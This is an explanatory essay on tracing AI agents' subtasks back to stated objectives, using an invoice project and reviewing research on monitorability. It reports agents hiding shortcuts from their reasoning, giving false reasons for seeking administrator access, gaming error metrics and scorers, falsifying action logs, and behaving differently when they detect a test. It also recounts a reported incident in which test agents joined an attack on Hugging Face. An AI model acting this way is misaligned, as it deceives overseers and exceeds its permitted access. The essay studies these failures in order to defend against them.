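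Sometimes an agent is wrong about whether a subtask will help. The orchestrator in the invoice project plans to send suppliers a standard template (T-6) because it expects clearer invoices to reduce misread amounts. If the company's own scanner causes the misreadings, the template won't reduce them, and the recorded reason will be mistaken even though it is the orchestrator's actual reason.

An agent can also choose a subtask for one reason and then record a different, plausible one. Suppose the orchestrator requests administrator access (T-11) because broad access made its tasks easier during training. The record requires a parent, so the orchestrator enters O-1, the target for errors, and explains that an administrator can correct supplier entries faster. That is true, but it isn't why the orchestrator made the request. This matters even if the work is useful, because the company will expect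 the orchestrator to stop using the access once the entries are correct, and the recorded reason is a poor guide to whether it will.

Finally, the agent can misread the objective. An orchestrator might take the error rate in O-1 to mean the rate in the monthly report and create a subtask, T-16, that tells the checking program to ignore differences under $100. The reported rate would fall, but the company would still be paying the wrong amounts. T-16 follows from O-1 as the orchestrator read it.

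Better data on the causes of errors would expose the mistake in T-6, but it wouldn't help with T-11, where the recorded reason is true, or T-16, where somebody has to ask what the company meant by "error".

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what drove the model's behavior. Their experiments examine chains of thought, so the findings apply to trace links only by analogy.

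Most of the early tests used hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often disclosed using such hints less than 20% of the time, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts. James Chua and Owain Evans found the same year that reasoning models were much more faithful than non-reasoning models, but their study covered only three reasoning models and one type of hint, according to *Lie to Me* (2026).

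Those models are all old now, and planted hints are artificial, but more recent work has found unfaithful reasoning without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also describes a way to test a model's explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies. In some of the cases it found, the reasoning contains no false statement but leaves out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model did. The reason for T-11 would be of this type.

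A model's written reasoning seems to affect its answer more when the task is harder. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the rest of the model's work follows them. The finding is discouraging for trace links, because a one-sentence reason for a subtask is easy to write and the agent may not need it to choose the subtask.

Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve math problems without showing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,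 according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

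Reasoning can also be open about what the model is doing and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the assignment. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source document when their safety training conflicts with this. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81%. When GPT-4o failed, it usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned departing from it. In 65% of the cases with such a conflict, Claude's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then produced an unfaithful answer. That reasoning would look responsible to anyone who hadn't seen the original instruction, which asked for something else. A reviewer of trace links therefore needs to see the company's own statement next to the agent's reason.

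### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

An accident at Google suggests why training agents to write better trace links might go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by changing a test so that it always passes.

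Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to:

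$$126 \times 0.364 \approx 46$$

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was one small run, and no production model came from it, but other penalties may have similar effects. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions an AISI experiment in which a penalty for drifting too far from the original model led to unfaithful reasoning.

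The same could happen with links. Suppose a company trains its orchestrator by giving it one point for each subtask with a well-formed link. The orchestrator has 12 subtasks, two of them without a parent. It can drop those two and score 10, or invent parents for them and score 12. Subtracting a point for each orphan wouldn't help, because inventing parents would still score 12. The orchestrator would learn to write links, and might also learn to create more subtasks to link.

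*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes the general point that models rewarded for giving good reasons become good at producing acceptable ones. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi draws a strict rule from similar evidence, that a model should be trained only on its results and never on the signal people use to detect misbehavior. For the invoice project, that would mean rewarding the orchestrator for fewer errors and unchanged payment terms, and keeping the links out of its training.

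That is harder than it sounds, because a company that keeps rewriting its orchestrator's instructions until the orphan check stops raising flags is also selecting for links that pass, only more slowly. Links also differ from the reasoning in Google's run because an agent writes them for someone else to read. There seem to be no published experiments on rewarding trace links, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be.

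### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive was to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

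Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They also believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack was partly an attempt to get around an obstacle that didn't exist.

A trace check might have accepted the attack. An agent could have recorded this chain:

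| Work | Parent the agent could name | Does the work serve that parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into another company's systems | Learn how the scorer works | It might |
| Learn how the scorer works | Get a passing score | Yes |
| Get a passing score | Complete the assigned exercise | Only if the score is the purpose of the exercise |

The misreading is in the last row. An orphan check would flag nothing. A model that judges contribution, as in Task Shield, would probably pass the first two rows and could easily pass the last, since a passing score normally shows that somebody has completed an exercise.

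The result would depend on the top-level objective the humans had written. If it were "get the highest possible score", the attack would serve it. If it were "find a way to exploit this flaw in this program", learning about the scorer would contribute nothing, and a careful checker should flag it. A separate limit such as "act only on the systems in this exercise" would make the violation even clearer.

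The check would also have to trace the work back to those statements. One agent coordinated much of the effort to deceive the scorer and gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided further. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The immediate parent of that work was a request from another agent, and no human had asked for it.

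The agents' reasoning was often candid. They recognized that the attack was outside their task, and over 90% of the 533 that were already active on their message board quickly joined in anyway. One that stayed out called it malicious activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the reason agents gave most often was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. If they had put that reason in a trace record, a person reading it would have seen the problem at once.

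The agents might have written something more acceptable if they had known that somebody would use the record to approve their work. The investigators found few attempts to deceive humans, but one agent did give a malicious change a misleading description. The agents were very interested in altering the records of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but not in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one of its suggestions is that the agents may have learned not to worry about who reads their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If that is right, it's another argument for keeping trace links out of training.

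### Having another agent write the link

If the agent that creates a subtask favors its own plan, a company could have a different agent write the links. This helps most when the first agent has misread the objective. A second agent given O-1 and the description of T-16, but not the orchestrator's reason, might well ask how ignoring errors would reduce them.

An independent second agent's explanation can establish whether a subtask could be justified, but it does much less to uncover the orchestrator's real motive, because the second agent doesn't know it. Asked what T-7 is for, the second agent might answer that payroll records can reveal employees posing as suppliers. That could be a better reason than the orchestrator's own, but it would make the record less accurate. The company needs other evidence to find out why the orchestrator chose the subtask.

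AI agents that review other agents' work can also misjudge it, as METR's investigation shows. METR had about 1,300 long transcripts and little time, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, METR says one of these readers failed to spell out that the misleading change was malicious and deceptive. A second reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either reader was lying, but the second treated the other agents' approval as an excuse, when only the humans running the test could have authorized the work.

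An independent writer should be a different model from the one it checks and should work from the human's statements. Even then, two models with similar training may find the same bad reason convincing.

### Attaching a prediction to the link

A reason is easier to test when the agent also records what should happen if it is right. For T-4, which corrects the supplier database, the orchestrator could predict that the share of invoices naming the wrong supplier will fall from 0.7% to 0.35%. If it doesn't, the link was mistaken.

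The company needs enough data to tell the difference. In a sample of 1,000 invoices, it should expect about seven such errors if T-4 does nothing and 3.5 if the prediction is right. Suppose it accepts the link when it finds four or fewer. The chance that a useless T-4 passes is about:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{7^k e^{-7}}{k!} \approx 17\%$$

A successful T-4 would also fail about 27% of the time. With 10,000 invoices, the expected numbers are 70 and 35, which are easy to distinguish.

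Agents can also game predictions by making ones that are almost certain to come true, such as "At least one entry will be corrected," which provide almost no evidence for the stated reason. An agent that misreads its objective can also make a precise prediction that comes true, as when T-16 lowers the reported error rate to exactly 1%. Somebody other than the orchestrator should therefore choose what to measure, such as the amount the company overpays its suppliers. Predictions can only be checked after a step is taken, which is too late if the step is irreversible.

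The company can also test a prediction about the agent itself, in the way that *Would this change your answer?* suggests. If the orchestrator really wants administrator access to correct the supplier database, it should stop asking when the database needs no correction:

1. Give 20 fresh copies of the orchestrator the original objective, and count how many request administrator access.
2. Give 20 more the same objective, with a note that the database is already correct.
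3. Compare the two counts.

If 18 copies in the first group and 17 in the second request access, the stated reason explains very little. If only two in the second group request it, the reason probably influences the orchestrator. This comparison can't be made with a human engineer, who would remember the first attempt.

But the copies may behave differently if they recognize the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that the company should make its test look like an ordinary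 project.

### Comparing the link with the work

A company can also compare what an agent wrote with what it did. Suppose the agent wrote in the record for T-4 that it would correct names and addresses, but the accounting system's log shows that it also changed bank accounts. A reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing the agent's motive.

What a model says about its work sometimes differs from what it does. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes 13 controlled experiments on models that promise to follow instructions about how to work and then don't. peralice found a subtler case, in which Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

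It is hard to know where to look for a fault in a long project. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which reconstructs subtasks from the log of a failed run, writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each, and checks whether the output meets them. In one example, an orchestrator noted that a place had to be within a five-minute walk, but the agent searching the web ignored the limit. CHIEF identified the agent responsible for a failure about 77% of the time. It found the exact faulty step in 29% of the runs from hand-built systems and 52% of those from automatically generated ones. All these runs were already known to have failed, so spotting a false link in a project that seems to be going well would probably be harder.

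The comparison also depends on an accurate log. METR found that agents had falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it saw were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. For T-4, the reviewer should use the accounting system's log, provided the orchestrator has no permission to change it, which is another reason to refuse T-11.

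### Limits that hold whatever the reason

The company could block some actions whatever reason the agent gives. If the accounting system rejects any change an agent makes to payment terms, it doesn't matter whether the agent was mistaken, made up its reason or misread C-3.

After agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, well outside their task, AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened the agents' internet access before resuming most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It also added monitoring during tests. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so tighter limits may make the tests less realistic.

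Limits also have gaps, because somebody has to think of them in advance. The company might protect payment terms and bank accounts without considering that an agent could change what counts as an error. Limits can fail in practice too. In July, OpenAI intended to keep its agents apart, but they found a way around the separation.

### The case for keeping an unreliable record

There is good evidence that companies should monitor agents' stated reasons as well as their actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could reveal shortcuts far better than looking only at its actions and outputs, and that even a weaker model could do the reading. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user, but whose reasoning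 showed that it had recognized both the rule and a way to comply.

Google's accidental penalty made the model disclose its shortcuts much less often, but at the end of the run its reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

Even a false statement can help, because a reviewer can check it. An agent that records nothing about T-4 can change a bank account without contradicting itself. If it has written that it will change only names and addresses, a reviewer can use the log entry for the bank account change to show that the record is false. An agent that lies also has to keep its links consistent with its predictions, its messages to other agents and the work itself, which becomes harder as the project grows.

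Comparing an AI's account with its work can expose a false account only if somebody does it, and a false account can make people less likely to check. When the automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first believed the model's account and suspected that the graders had bugs. Only a closer look at the code showed that the account was false. Without it, peralice might have trusted the graders from the start.

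The argument for keeping records is much stronger when an AI's stated reason is specific. A vague reason like "reduces errors" gives a reviewer almost nothing to compare with the log, but may still reassure someone who is deciding whether to read the log.

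## Deciding how much tracing is worth its cost

A specific reason takes longer to check than a vague one, and a company with thousands of subtasks can't check every reason carefully, so it needs some idea of how much tracing helps. A good experiment has tested this with people who maintain software. The evidence on AI agents is much thinner, so a company that uses them has to rely more on calculations of its own costs.

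### An experiment with ready-made links

Standards had required traceability for decades before anybody tested whether it helped. In *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (2012), Mäder and Egyed wrote that they knew of no published evaluation, and ran an experiment with 52 people. Their *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 71 people. The participants worked on two existing programs and had trace links for half of the tasks.

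Antony gives more details in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*. Antony works for a company that sells traceability tools, but the main results match the researchers' own summary. The programs were GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, the healthcare system that researchers also use to test link recovery. Participants completed the eight tasks, four for each program, a total of 461 times. The GanttProject tasks came from real bug reports. For iTrust, the researchers compared old and new descriptions of what the program should do and turned the differences into change requests.

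Participants with links could click one to open the relevant file with the linked part highlighted. Everyone sketched their solutions on paper instead of writing code, so the results would depend less on programming skill. The researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct, and accepted any approach that would have worked.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
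| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |
| Time spent per correct solution | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |

Participants with links were 24% faster and produced about 50% more correct solutions, a rise of 24 percentage points in the share of solutions that were correct. The last row combines the two effects by dividing the time by that share. In the earlier run, participants with links were 21% faster and produced 60% more correct solutions. The two results agree well, but they come from the same researchers and the same design. Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the experiment.

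The biggest limitation is that Mäder and Egyed supplied the links ready-made, so the participants benefited without having to write them or keep them current. The experiment also couldn't show what happens when a developer trusts an outdated link. The participants only sketched their changes on paper, and a developer without links might have noticed a mistake while coding or testing. They were also new to the code. Someone who has worked on a program for years probably gains less from links, but a subagent that has just received its instructions is in much the same position as the participants.

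All but two participants felt the links had helped them. One found them confusing at times and wanted comments on them, which slightly supports recording a reason with each link.

### Links and defects in real projects

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up study of finished software by Mäder and Patrick Rempel. They divided medium to large open-source projects into components and measured how far each component's existing links would support a particular development activity. For example, developers can work out what a changed requirement affects only if the requirement links to some code. They then compared these measures with the number of defects in each component. Their full account, published in 2017, covers 24 projects and four activities. More complete links were associated with a lower defect rate for three of the four activities.

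This is useful because it concerns real defects instead of sketches. But nobody assigned the links at random, and careful developers may both keep better links and write better code. Rempel describes tracing in most projects as unplanned and often an afterthought, so a team that does it thoroughly is unusual and probably thorough about testing too. Comparing components within the same project reduces this problem, since they share a manager and a set of rules, but one component may still have better developers than another, or be simpler and therefore easier both to link and to get right.

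The same objection applies more strongly to Jama Software's *Requirements Traceability Measured & Benchmarked for the First Time*, which covers over 40,000 projects. Projects with higher traceability scores ran their tests and found defects faster, but even a sample this large doesn't show that traceability caused the difference. Jama Software also sells the tools that produce such scores.

### What people pay for links

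There are few good figures on how much work tracing takes. One estimate in RE Magazine, a publication for requirements engineers, concerns a public medical insurance system with 2.7 million lines of code. Adding a requirement link by hand to each of its 45,262 methods (small units of code) would take 90,524 hours, assuming two hours each. That is about 50 years of work for one person, and most of the original developers have probably left. Even at ten minutes per method, the job would take one person more than four years.

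Linking old code to requirements takes a long time because few of the possible links are real. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* reports that true links often make up only 1% to 5% of all pairs of a requirement and a code file in the standard test sets. The iTrust set is near the bottom of that range, with 286 links among about 29,600 pairs. Checking each pair for ten seconds would take a person 82 hours, or about 17 minutes per link found. A developer who records each link while writing the code might need two minutes per link, or less than ten hours for all 286.

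We can compare these figures with the experiment's results, much as Mäder and Egyed did in their first estimate of costs and benefits. Links saved about 3.5 minutes per task. If each wrong solution takes an hour to repair, avoiding 24 of them per 100 tasks saves another 14.4 minutes per task on average.

| How the 286 links came about | Cost | Tasks needed to repay it, counting only faster work | Tasks needed, counting repairs too |
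|---|---|---|---|
| A person searches for them afterward | 82 hours | about 1,400 | about 275 |
| Developers record them as they work | 9.5 hours | about 160 | about 32 |

Most of the benefit of tracing comes from fewer mistakes, so tracing is worth more where mistakes do more harm. The calculation leaves out the work of keeping links current, which could easily exceed the work of recording them.

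Practitioners seem to take a similar view. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz surveyed 55 of them and interviewed 14 for *Why don't we trace?* (2023). Cost kept them from tracing more, though they believed the benefits outweighed it. They did most of their tracing by hand and didn't expect tools to replace people. These are opinions, and the researchers found participants mostly through LinkedIn, Reddit and email. The paper also cites a 2005 survey of nine projects that attributed poor tracing to the lack of any direct, tangible benefit to the project. Krause and colleagues found that the benefits of tracing a requirement back to its origin depend strongly on who uses the links and for what.

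A company can also trace some things more carefully than others. In *Value-Based Requirements Traceability*, Egyed, Grünbacher and colleagues (2007) start from the problem that a company has to decide how good its links should be before it knows how they will be used. From three case studies, they conclude that the first set of links should cover the system broadly but can be imprecise. The company then refines the links that matter most, and others later if its priorities change. For the insurance system, this could mean linking each requirement to a rough area of the code and tracing to individual methods only for the rules that decide who gets paid.

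### AI agents with and without links

None of these studies measured whether tracing prevents accidents or keeps AI agents on task. No published trial seems to have compared agents given links from their subtasks to a human's objective with agents working without them. The closest trials come from programming, where the links connect requirements to code.

In *RepoTrace*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change the same program over many rounds. When agents failed after the first round, 55% of their changes were to files that the human solution hadn't touched. Their system, also called RepoTrace, therefore sends the agent a list before each round of the files the new requirement probably concerns and the earlier work it might disturb. They tested it on 26 programming tasks with 227 rounds in total. An agent passes a round only if the program passes every test for the new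 requirement and for all earlier ones still in force.

| Model | Rounds passed without RepoTrace | Rounds passed with it | Change in text the model had to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14% | 36% | −28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 36% | +79% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23% | 28% | +99% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 12% | 11% | +21% |

The gains are large for two models, small for one and absent for Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be capable enough to use the information. With DeepSeek, RepoTrace also helped the agent preserve earlier work. The program passed an average of 89% of the tests from previous rounds with RepoTrace and 57% without it.

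That last result is the most relevant to AI subtasks, because an agent that forgets an earlier requirement is like one that forgets C-3, the limit on payment terms. But besides links, the message contains a map of how the files depend on one another and a reminder to build and test the program, and the trial doesn't separate the effects of the three.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to isolating the effect of the links with TraceDev, a team of five agents that turns requirements into software. One agent, the validator, maintains a graph that links requirements, designs and code, and sends work back when a link is missing. With the validator, the code appeared to implement 55% of the functions the researchers checked, compared with 40% without it. Removing the validator took away both the graph and the repairs it prompted, so part of the gain may come from another round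 of checking.

The validator also accounted for most of the time TraceDev took. With one model, TraceDev needed 385 seconds for each set of requirements, while two systems without such a graph needed 220 and 169. With another model, TraceDev used fewer tokens than either of them. So links don't always make a team of agents more expensive to run, though wrong links can lead agents to make unnecessary changes.

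Even good links may do little about goal drift, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one example, an agent that verifies answers accepts only those beyond all doubt, and the team wastes its effort. The link would still be correct, because verifying answers serves the goal. In the invoice project, a subagent could similarly drift by measuring the error rate on larger and larger samples under T-1. An orphan check would find nothing, so the company would need a limit on time or money to catch this.

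### What made teams of agents safer

Trace links are only one way to keep a team's work tied to its objective. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several others. They compared a single AI agent with a team of one project manager agent and eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even a perfect program would have spent:

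$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445 \text{ per patient}$$

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favor, and teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's behavior or from the same team's results on a different task.

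The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the average change in the safety score across five models, in percentage points, compared with the unmodified team.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | +15.2 | +5.3 |
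| Safety lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead and the document each helped on some models and tasks but not others, and only the combination was fairly reliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the safety lead had permission to change any file.

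Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, so other factors must also contribute. The researchers observed these behaviors instead of assigning them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

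There are other reasons for caution. The researchers tested only Claude models, and they chose both programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap there. A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient would score 100%. The researchers used the single agent as their standard for a sensible balance, and on sepsis the combined change went beyond that standard.

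The sepsis teams would probably have passed an orphan check, because the manager had divided the work into eight modules that each had an obvious place in the program. But nobody tested whether the modules together met the safety goal. A company with a small budget might therefore do better to appoint one agent to protect its limits than to demand longer trace records from every agent. In the invoice project, that agent would run T-14, the check on payment terms, and could stop or change any other subtask that threatened C-3. The numbered objective already serves some of the purposes of the safety document, provided that every agent receives it.

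### When tracing pays

Tracing is worth doing when the losses it prevents are larger than the cost of writing and reviewing the links. Let $S$ be the number of stray subtasks that tracing stops, meaning subtasks that serve no purpose the principal has stated, and let $L$ be the average loss each would have caused. If there are $N$ subtasks, a link costs $w$ to write, and the reviewer handles $F$ flags at a cost of $v$ each, tracing pays when:

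$$S L > N w + F v$$

Take the earlier example of 1,000 subtasks, in which a check raised 67 flags and 18 of them were real. At six minutes per flag, the reviewer needs 402 minutes, or 6.7 hours. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, that is $402, or $22.33 for each stray subtask. Suppose an agent can write a link for one cent. All 1,000 links then add $10, and the break-even point is:

$$L = \frac{10 + 402}{18} \approx \$23$$

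So tracing is worth its cost if a stray subtask would do more than $23 of damage on average. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes all 18 stray subtasks and that nothing else would have stopped them. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total cost | Stray subtasks stopped | Break-even loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $412 | 18 | $23 |
| A person writes the links, at five minutes each | $5,402 | 18 | $300 |
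| Somebody also audits 59 links, at three minutes each | $589 | 18 | $33 |
| Each of the 49 false alarms delays work worth $10 | $902 | 18 | $50 |
| Other controls would have stopped half the stray subtasks | $412 | 9 | $46 |
| The reviewer stops only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment | $412 | about 2.4 | $168 |

AI makes the biggest difference in the second row. When people write the links, writing makes up 93% of the cost, and tracing makes sense only where mistakes are expensive, as in aircraft. When agents write them, reviewing makes up 98% of the cost, so cheaper models will hardly change the total. Lowering it much further will require fewer flags, faster reviews or fewer missed problems.

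A more accurate check can therefore make review much cheaper. With the error rates of Anthropic's checker after its second look, the reviewer would have only about 21 flags to read, and the break-even loss would fall to $8. The fast filter alone would catch about two more stray subtasks, but because of its extra false alarms, each of those two would cost about $243 to find. That is worth spending for payments but not for draft templates.

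As the number of subtasks grows, the review can become too much for one person. With 10,000 subtasks the reviewer would need 67 hours, and people who approve requests all day become less careful. The break-even point stays the same, because the number of flags grows in proportion to the number of stray subtasks.

The average loss is also the hardest number to estimate, because a few subtasks can account for nearly all of the loss. Suppose 17 of the 18 stray subtasks would each waste a dollar of computing, and the last, a request for administrator access, has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 fraud. The expected loss is $17 plus $500, or $517, which is slightly more than the $412 cost of tracing. Without that request, the expected loss would be only $17, and tracing would cost far more than it saved.

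### Which subtasks to trace first

A reviewer who could have found the access request first would have prevented most of the expected loss in six minutes. The company should therefore rank subtasks by how likely each is to be stray, multiplied by the damage it would do. With some guessed figures for the invoice project:

| Subtask | Chance that it is stray | Loss if it is | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
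| T-11: get permanent administrator access | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| T-7: collect payroll records | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| T-4: correct the supplier database | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| T-9: draw up a schedule | 2% | $20 | $0.40 |

A six-minute review costs $6, so the first three are worth reading and the schedule isn't. The guesses can be rough, because the decision stays the same even if the company has overestimated the danger of T-4 tenfold or underestimated that of T-9 tenfold.

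The subtasks to read first are those that nobody can undo, those that acquire access, money or personal data, and those that could break one of the company's limits. Work that has passed through several agents should also come early, because an agent may drop a condition at each handoff. A single agent that spends ten minutes tidying a backed-up folder hardly needs trace links.

Value-based tracing needs one change for AI agents. Egyed and colleagues wanted to save effort on writing links, but an agent can write them with almost no effort. The company should therefore save effort on reading the records instead. The agent should record a parent and a reason for every subtask straight away, since nobody can reliably recover the reason later. The company can then go back to a record if a subtask turns out to matter more than it seemed, as with T-5, which affected payment dates.

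The reviewer should also read a few small subtasks at random. Otherwise an agent could split a large step into pieces that each look too small to be worth six minutes.
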